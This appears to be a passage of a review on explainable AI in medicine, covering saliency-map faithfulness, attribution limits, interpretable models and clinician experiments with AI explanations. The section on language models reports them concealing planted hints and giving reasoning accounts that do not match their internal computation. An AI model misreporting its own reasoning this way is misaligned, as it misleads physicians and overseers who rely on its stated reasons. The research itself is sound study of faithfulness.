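Some systems show similar past cases, as the multiple sclerosis prototype in Desmoulin's study did. The software searches an archive for patients who resemble the present one and displays their diagnoses or outcomes. Nearest-neighbour models calculate their output directly from such cases, so the display shows the actual basis of the result. With a neural network, the cases only illustrate the result, and the network may have scored the present patient highly for a reason unrelated to the resemblance.

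Tracing an output to training examples addresses a different question, which is how much each training case contributed to the score. In principle, the influence of a case is

(score from the model trained on all cases) − (score from the model trained on all cases except this one)

Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks on 76,491 X-rays, so measuring the effect of every image exactly would require training each network 76,491 more times. Practical methods estimate these effects from a single trained model. The estimates are hard to check because retraining on the same images in another order can shift the score by more than one image does.

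Language models can write out their reasons before or after they answer. In a chain of thought, the model produces intermediate steps before its answer, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. These steps can therefore influence the answer, unlike a justification the user requests afterwards. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users often see only a summary from a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing", instead of the full chain of thought.

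| Method | Question it tries to answer | Kind of opacity it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, LIME, saliency maps | Which inputs raised this score? | Inference opacity |
| Counterfactuals | What change would have altered the output? | Inference opacity |
| Similar past cases | What happened to patients like this one? | Access opacity; inference opacity only if the model calculates its output from those cases |
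| Tracing to training examples | Which training cases raised or lowered this score? | Training opacity |
| Written reasoning | What argument leads to this answer? | Inference opacity, if the text describes what the model did |

None of these methods supplies missing evidence, such as how often the model is right at the physician's own hospital.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what the model did, and plausible to the extent that it convinces the reader. Suppose an X-ray model relies on the metal marker in the corner of the image. A heat map that highlights the marker is faithful, though it makes no medical sense. If the map instead highlights a shadow in the lower lung, it looks sensible but misrepresents what the model did. Physicians can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but checking faithfulness requires testing the model.

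Some evaluations of heat maps measure only plausibility. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 model for chest X-rays, and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs and chest. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 maps came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review cannot show whether the maps look different when the model is wrong. Plausibility ratings also cannot show whether covering the highlighted area would have changed the model's output.

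In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimal test of faithfulness. Everything a model has learned is in its parameters, so replacing them with random numbers should change the explanation. For the formula *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, a gradient-based explanation is the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new explanation. A second test retrains the model on shuffled labels, which should also change the explanation. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps depended on neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

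Plain Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomization test. When Chapagai and colleagues randomized the final-layer weights of their two networks, the average correlation between the old and new maps was 0.030 for one network and −0.125 for the other. This rules out the worst failure, a map that doesn't depend on what the model has learned, but a map can pass this test and still misrepresent how the model used what it learned.

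A more demanding test removes parts of the image, starting with those that the map ranks highest. If the ranking is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly, so its average over the whole procedure should be low. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied this test to a breast MRI model, using 116 test scans. Their results depended heavily on how they removed the areas. When they painted the areas black, the average confidence was 0.347 for Grad-CAM's ranking and 0.355 for a random ranking. When they made the network ignore the areas, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512. Black patches probably disrupt the model's predictions wherever they fall, which makes good and bad rankings hard to tell apart. The order of the explanation methods also changed with the removal procedure. The model classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so that order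 may not hold for better models, but the test's results would probably still depend on how the areas are removed.

### Pointing to the right place

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with the places where radiologists saw disease, across ten conditions. The gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

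Four years later, Chapagai and colleagues found that the gap remained. Using 520 findings from the same benchmark, they checked whether the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network, the older type of image model, and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The results varied greatly between conditions. On X-rays from the training hospital, the convolutional network's maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which are hard to miss. On X-rays from Hanoi, they located 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, a subtle change at the edge of the lung.

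A heat map that misses the lesion may still be faithful, because the model may have used something else. Nor does closer overlap with the lesion necessarily make a map more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour model with an extra objective for its heat maps, which then overlapped better with the tumours. Tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. The score improved from 0.73 to 0.78 on a test that restores the highest-ranked areas first, but worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 on the removal test, where lower is better. A third measure stayed at 0.57.

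*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested the same distinction more directly. For 984 findings that radiologists had marked with boxes, the researchers covered each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn, recorded how much the score changed, and compared these changes with the heat map. They concluded that the map from PACE, their own method for finding disease, was "a localizer, not an explanation of the model". Gradient-based maps are only somewhat better suited to explaining a model. In an earlier study that the paper cites, such maps had correlations of only 0.209 and 0.170 with the effect of covering each area.

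### When methods disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same output. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each explanation's heat map concentrated on the chest and compared the results across methods. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.657 to 0.792, while LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.063 to 0.454. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM differed from both. A physician who sees only one heat map cannot tell whether another method would have highlighted a different area.

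Two methods can disagree about the same model without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME measures the effect of hiding a patch, and a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in brightness. A single method can also give different results for different models. Hildt describes a study of Alzheimer's disease in which researchers trained three networks on brain scans, each more than 82% accurate, and applied LIME to all of them. The brain regions that LIME marked as important overlapped only partly. The networks may really have used different regions, or LIME may have approximated some of the networks badly, and the maps alone are not enough to tell which.

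There is also a mathematical limit on what attributions can reveal. Compare the pneumonia model from the Shapley example with a second, invented model:

| Signs present | Score, first model | Score, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Fever alone | 20% | 55% |
| Infiltrate alone | 50% | 85% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

In the second model, fever adds 45 points if it comes first and subtracts 5 if it comes second, an average of 20. The infiltrate adds 75 if first and 25 if second, an average of 50. A patient with both signs therefore gets the same explanation from both models. But if the fever went away, the first model's score would fall to 50% and the second's would rise to 85%. The physician can't tell from "fever: +20" which of these would happen.

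Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a much more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). It covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares always add up to the total and that treat sums of models consistently. For model types as flexible as neural networks, these methods are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at showing how a score would respond to a change in an input, though they may work well on many actual models. A simple alternative is to change the input and run the model again. A physician who wants to know whether a patient's fever affects the score would learn more from rerunning the model with a normal temperature than from the original score's attribution.

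### Hospital markers and individual errors

Heat maps can show that a model relies on the wrong part of an image. Zech and colleagues found the metal marker this way. They trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, then averaged its heat maps over many images and saw strong signals in the corners. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes a similar finding by DeGrave and colleagues, whose COVID-19 models distinguished patients by side markers, written annotations and image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

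In both cases, researchers were looking for shortcuts and had many images to compare. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder situation by planting artificial signals in training images, so they knew what each model had learned to use. The explanations were ineffective when users did not already know what the signal was, especially if it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to the planted signal in models that did not use it. A scanner's exposure settings affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image, so a model that recognised the scanner from them could easily produce a reassuring map centred on the lungs.

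Physicians usually want to know whether a model is wrong about a particular patient more than they want to audit it. Chapagai and colleagues designed their study to answer that question. They trained two networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions in total. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and site. For each flag, the researchers calculated the share of the heat map's colour that fell on the chest and divided it by the share of the image the chest occupied. If the networks make errors because they rely on areas outside the chest, this ratio should be lower for false alarms than for correct flags.

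The concentration of the heat maps mostly did not distinguish correct flags from wrong ones. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, its AUC was 0.484, slightly worse than chance. The distance of the score above the threshold, which requires no explanation, reached 0.646. In Hanoi, the heat maps carried some information, with an AUC of 0.618, but the score alone was still better at 0.685. Adding the heat map measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, it made the detector for the convolutional network worse, because more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer errors in Hanoi.

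The convolutional network has a mathematical property that makes this result more interesting. Before Grad-CAM drops the negative cells, the values in its map have a simple relation to the score:

average of the map's cells ∝ *z* − *b*

where *z* is the running total that the model converts into a score and *b* is a constant. The map therefore divides the evidence behind the score among the parts of the image exactly, at least for the last step of the calculation. It still could not identify the wrong flags. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for a disease, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does in a true case. Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful for catching mistakes.

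The study included no radiologists and reduced each map to one number, so a person comparing the map with the X-ray might notice something the number does not reflect, such as an old scar.

### What language models write about their answers

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition fits poorly with the others, since a chain of thought could accurately describe bad reasoning, and Barez and colleagues say that this condition is not strict.

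In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Researchers have also examined the internal calculations of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. But when asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits.

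*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, ChatGPT chose that answer in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it anyway. Similarly, a physician who typed "I think this is pneumonia" could receive an argument for pneumonia that cited fever and crackles but not the physician's suggestion, even if that suggestion had influenced the answer.

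In another experiment, the models had to quote the passage of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues then blanked out one passage at a time, and the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model could use one of them and still find the answer without it. Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking out passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

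Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with false ones. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests. When models could write at greater length, they mentioned the hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning that appears without planted hints. For example, a model may answer yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and give an argument for each answer.

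Recent faithfulness results vary too much for a single figure to describe all language models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 models in which faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. It also cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Earlier work summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and reports finding no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal calculations.

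Many developers rely on a model's written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 about medicine, the central claims depended on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning. Lack and colleagues would discourage showing users such reasoning at all. That seems too strong, since the text can still be useful to a physician who checks it as a medical argument and does not take it as a report of how the model reached its answer.

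### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made one of the best-known cases against post hoc explanations in medicine in their 2021 paper *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that a heat map leaves the most important step to the physician, who must work out what the model responded to in the highlighted area. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to pneumonia, to the outline of the heart beside it, or to a texture that no human would notice. People tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that explanations cannot reassure a physician about an individual patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead.

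In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen argued that post hoc explanations are rationalisations, because a second algorithm produces them by finding a simple account that fits the first algorithm's outputs. They called these explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding they provide "ersatz".

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does but argue, as Holm does, that an approximation can still be useful. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in the input, which is a practical kind of understanding even if the explanations get the model's inner workings wrong. They also cite evidence that heat maps can improve radiologists' decisions,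 though other experiments have found conflicting results. They argue that critics apply a double standard, because human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment.

The first reply is the strongest, because it makes a claim that researchers can test for each method and model. The comparison with human experts is less convincing. Barez and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to ask more of models, because people can check a human expert's reasons against other evidence, and developers can inspect a model's calculation in a way that nobody can inspect a physician's brain. Hatherley and colleagues add that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really protecting their own position. But they concede that the manager would still reject the proposal if money became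 available. Similarly, a physician who is told that a model's score rests on an infiltrate expects the score to fall if the infiltrate proves to be an artefact, but it may not if the explanation is unfaithful.

Hatherley and colleagues also overstate one piece of evidence against their own position. They say the 2018 sanity checks showed that post hoc methods give reassuring explanations even for untrained models. That was true of some methods but not of Grad-CAM, so the critics' general claim needs the same qualification. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations to avoid misleading ones, but this would not help much where methods disagree as widely as LIME and Grad-CAM did on chest X-rays, because an average of two conflicting maps may describe neither the model nor the disease.

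### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should from the start build models that people can follow, instead of leaving a model unexplained or adding a doubtful explanation afterwards. One of her reasons is that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. Every post hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Rudin also wrote that saliency maps "do not explain anything except where the network is looking".

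Rudin also disputes, on empirical grounds, the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, especially for data in tables, such as ages, test results and past diagnoses. For example, American courts have used a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three rules, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, was about as accurate. A judge can learn those rules quickly and notice if the record of previous offences contains a mistake.

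Such a model would also make many shortcuts obvious. If a pneumonia scorecard included the line "metal marker in corner: 2 points", somebody would object before a hospital used it. The line "portable X-ray machine: 2 points" might be accepted, because hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move, and a reader would need some knowledge of the hospital to see that the line measures where the patient was X-rayed.

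One objection to Rudin's logical argument is that it applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. An explanation of one output can leave out most of the calculation and still be right about the part it describes, just as a physician can truthfully say that a patient died of pneumonia without listing every event in the body. Barez and colleagues likewise count a simplified account as faithful if it gets the important causes right. The tests above show that many current explanations fall short of this standard, but future methods could meet it.

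A second objection concerns images and text. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) states the usual view that linear models and decision trees often cannot handle complex scans, so hospitals must trade some transparency for accuracy. Researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off by redesigning part of a neural network. *Soft-CAM* (2025) describes a network for retinal images and chest X-rays that produces a map of the evidence as part of calculating its output, so no second algorithm has to estimate it. But the earlier layers that create the evidence remain as hard to follow as before, and results from Chapagai and colleagues suggest that even an exact map of the final step may not warn of errors.

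Language models are further from Rudin's ideal. Barez and colleagues describe experiments with networks in which most connections are set to zero, which makes it easier to trace how the networks perform a task. Such a network would have to be much larger than an ordinary model to match its abilities, which is impractical at the scale of current language models.

The case for interpretable models is strongest for risk scores calculated from a patient's record, because simple formulas often have accuracy comparable to complex ones there. A vendor who offers a hospital an opaque model for this purpose should be able to say how much less accurate the best interpretable model would be on the same patients.

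## Whether explanations help experts tell good advice from bad

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without improving a physician's decisions. To test whether it improves them, researchers have to give experts the same advice with and without explanations and compare how many mistakes they make. They have to count mistakes separately for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that only makes experts agree with the advice more often can look like an improvement.

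### Agreeing more and judging better

Suppose a physician answers yes-or-no questions with an AI system's help, following its advice 70% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. After the vendor adds explanations, these figures rise to 85% and 65%. If the system is right in 80 of every 100 cases, the physician makes 66 correct decisions without explanations (56 by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice) and 75 with them. At a second hospital, where the patients differ from those in the training data, the same system is right in only 40 of 100 cases, and the explanations lower the number of correct decisions from 58 to 55.

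In general, if the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the physician follows right advice at a rate *r* and wrong advice at a rate *w*, the share of correct decisions is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

An explanation that raises *r* and *w* by the same amount helps if the system is right more than half the time and does harm if it is right less often than that. It doesn't make the physician better at telling right advice from wrong, since *r* is still 20 percentage points higher than *w*. A useful explanation should raise *r* and lower *w*, as in the last row below.

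| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions, system right in 80 | Correct decisions, system right in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66 | 58 |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 65% | 75 | 55 |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 40% | 76 | 68 |

With the better system, the persuasive explanation does almost as well as the informative one, so an experiment in which the advice is nearly always right cannot distinguish between them. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the researchers included only cases where the advice was correct. They acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired participants' performance.

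Persuasion has some value when the advice is good. A physician who always followed the first system would be right in 80 cases, more than in any row of the table. But a hospital that knows its system is this accurate can simply tell its physicians so. A persuasive explanation would also keep raising agreement after a new scanner or a different mix of patients made the advice worse.

### Deliberately biased advice

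Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested good and bad advice separately. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and look at their chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. They assessed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

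| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Both differences favour explanations but are small. For the biased model, the estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero or slightly harmful. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy clinicians lost by seeing the biased predictions.

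The explanations in this study contained signs that the model was wrong, whereas earlier evidence suggested that heat maps often contain little information about this. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers chose explanations that they thought would reveal the bias, because the model was focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. They expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions, but most of the harm remained. The harm came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

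The participants, whose median age was 34, were not radiologists, and they completed the survey online, so they may have looked less carefully than they would at a real patient's X-ray. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment on mammograms by Mohammad Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists did no better. Ninety-two radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details made them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method cannot account for the result.

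More detailed explanations can make experts less accurate. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 28 clinicians assessed breast images with increasingly detailed explanations, starting with a confidence score and adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were most accurate with the simplest version. The more detailed explanations were harder to understand and did not change how much the clinicians trusted the system.

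Some kinds of explanation may still be better than others. *Care to Explain?* (Drew Prinster and colleagues, 2024) compared local explanations, which concern the X-ray being read, with global ones, which concern how the system generally reaches decisions. The participants were 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest specialized in internal or emergency medicine. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

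Compared with global explanations, local ones raised physicians' accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, local explanations would lead to more correct decisions overall with any system that is right in more than a quarter of cases. However, wrong advice still misled physicians about three times in four with either kind of explanation.

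### Prescribing without an agreed right answer

Researchers can count right and wrong decisions only when the right answer is known. Intensive care doctors treating sepsis often disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues therefore measured how much AI advice changed doctors' prescriptions, without judging whether it improved them (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023).

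Eighty-six intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients they had no advice. For others they saw the doses fellow doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI suggestion with a list of the inputs that had most influenced it. The AI suggestion alone shifted the fluid prescription by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85. The vasopressor shifts were the same to two decimal places. The doctors took about as long over each patient with explanations (83 seconds) as without them (79 seconds), which suggests they did not study the explanations at length.

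Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The suggestion alone may already have influenced the doctors as much as anything could, or a list of inputs may be too basic to persuade anyone. Some doctors commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. This is a problem for designers, because a model can be valuable precisely when it uses patterns that doctors do not recognise, and an accurate explanation of those patterns may look implausible.

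Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed advice that came with an explanation, so a doctor's rating may not show whether an explanation influenced them. A study of 27 ophthalmologists that Ud Din and colleagues cite found that participants often overestimated how well they understood an AI system's output.

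*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes a later study by several of the same researchers, in which physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they examined a mannequin in a mock intensive care unit and received safe or unsafe advice from an AI. The physicians did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, which is when checking them could have helped most.

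### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

A system built around the signs that dermatologists already use has produced better results. Its developers asked 14 dermatologists to mark and name the features of melanoma in 3,611 images of melanomas and ordinary moles. They then trained a model to detect these features and to diagnose melanoma when it found at least two. The screen names the features and outlines where each one appears. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of the system, in which 116 clinicians diagnosed images with no AI, then with its diagnosis, and then with the explanation as well. Explanations increased the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system, but this doesn't show that their diagnoses became more accurate.

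In a second experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with the system's diagnoses alone and then with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (*P* = 0.013). Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

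This is among the better evidence for explanations because the comparison was with AI advice alone, but it has two weaknesses. The dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, always with explanations second, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The overall figure also combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. In an internal test, the system had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. If it did about as well on these images, dermatologists would have gained roughly the same 2.8 percentage points by agreeing with it 3.8 points more often, whether it was right or wrong.

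The eye-tracking results suggest that dermatologists did more than blindly agree with the system. Their eyes came to rest on the screen more often, a sign of greater mental effort, when they disagreed with the system and when the lesion was complex, so they were at least working harder when it mattered whose judgment was better.

### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map and may be more persuasive. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how explanations affected 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI model. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, they compared four versions of this help: the prediction with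 a confidence level alone, similar images, a heat map, or a written explanation from a language model.

Written explanations had a persuasive effect on lay people, much like the one in the worked example. When the AI was right, they increased accuracy more than any other version, by about 13% according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's university department. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy. Physicians were much less affected and benefited from assistance whether or not the AI was right. The article says that the harmful effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

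The physicians' results are encouraging, but primary care physicians see many skin complaints, so they could check a plausible explanation against their own knowledge. A surgeon who asks a language model about a rare kidney disease may be closer to the position of the lay people. The Harvard study of OpenEvidence found that clinicians often use such tools for questions outside their specialty.

Timing also mattered. Xu and colleagues report that both groups did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before forming their own opinion. However, Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians performed better overall when the advice came first. These findings are compatible, because seeing advice first probably makes people follow it more, which helps on average if most of it is right but hurts when it is wrong.

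Much less is known about how different explanations affect physicians when a language model advises them on a whole case. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), a paper on diagnosis with conversational AI, describes the effects of different presentations as insufficiently understood. It also notes that good explanations may partly restore the trust users lose when a system is unreliable. This is a questionable design goal, because users should trust a system less if it makes many mistakes, and an explanation that restores their trust without correcting the mistakes will increase over-reliance.

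Lack and colleagues argue that written reasoning makes deference more likely because it resembles the thinking of a competent person, though people must also believe that the system knows more than they do. They cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. Nagendran and colleagues mention a similar result from outside medicine, in which explained advice influenced people more than unexplained advice, but good explanations influenced them no more than poor ones. If that holds for physicians, the presence of an explanation is enough to persuade them, and improving its content may not protect them from bad advice.

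### Separating the explanation from the advice

Reviews of this evidence give quite different impressions, mainly because the studies they count make different comparisons. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Of the 34 that directly measured effects on decisions, 23 (about two-thirds) reported positive effects, 6 mixed effects, 4 none and 1 a negative effect.

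But the baseline in these studies could be AI advice without an explanation or no AI, and the totals combine the two. A comparison between unaided clinicians and clinicians who have explained advice counts any effect of the advice as an effect of the explanation. In one study with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and saliency maps. The predictions accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. The remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed after seeing explanations were changes for the worse.

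Other studies in the review that isolated the effect of the explanation also found little benefit. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when researchers added coloured saliency maps to AI predictions, and the 28 clinicians who assessed breast images did best without the maps. The count of 23 positive studies is therefore weak evidence that explanations add anything to advice.

Most of the studies were also small. Thirty-three of the 51 had ten or fewer participants, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. Only six directly measured whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies where explanations made things worse, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time whichever explanation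 they saw, although the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions.

Jackson and colleagues report less encouraging results. They included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers that tested what makes AI advice more or less effective. Of the 13 that measured the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that explained advice led to worse performance than unexplained advice. In two studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. In three, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the advice was wrong. One study found both effects, so its participants, like the physician in the worked example, agreed with the advice more without judging it better.

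The larger review by Strong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these improved understanding or accuracy. Twenty-two found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance. The two counts total 60, so at least seven studies reported both benefits and problems.

Studies of trust are harder to interpret, because greater trust is useful only if it goes to correct advice. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) covers seven studies on medical images, four of which linked explanations to greater trust. In one of them, 70% of the pathologists surveyed said explanations had increased their trust. Jackson and colleagues point to two studies in which explanations reduced clinicians' trust or understanding when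 the advice was wrong, which could help them reject it.

Meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many experiments, reach a similar conclusion for a wider range of tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Max Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but that adding explanations to AI advice had no detectable effect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Explanations made no significant difference. These averages agree with the medical results, but they may not apply to physicians because many participants were not experts in the task.

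Few experiments have involved experts in other professions. One of the most realistic was with professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. An earlier experiment with such analysts had suggested that explanations were useful. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work and found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods helped.

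### Who benefits, and on which tasks

Explanations that make less expert users more accurate may not help them tell good advice from bad. Nagendran and colleagues cite research by Susanne Gaube and colleagues on chest X-rays, in which explanations improved the accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists but not that of radiologists. Gaube and colleagues tested only correct advice, so it is unclear whether the non-specialists judged the advice better or accepted it more readily. In the dermatology study, lay people gained the most from explanations of correct advice and were also misled the most by explanations of wrong advice.

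Experts are better placed than non-experts to recognise wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely to follow it. In the experiment on local and global explanations, experts also benefited from explanations when the AI's reported certainty was low, while non-experts did not. A radiologist who knows that the system's certainty is low can look at the marked area and decide whether it shows pneumonia, but an emergency physician may not be able to tell.

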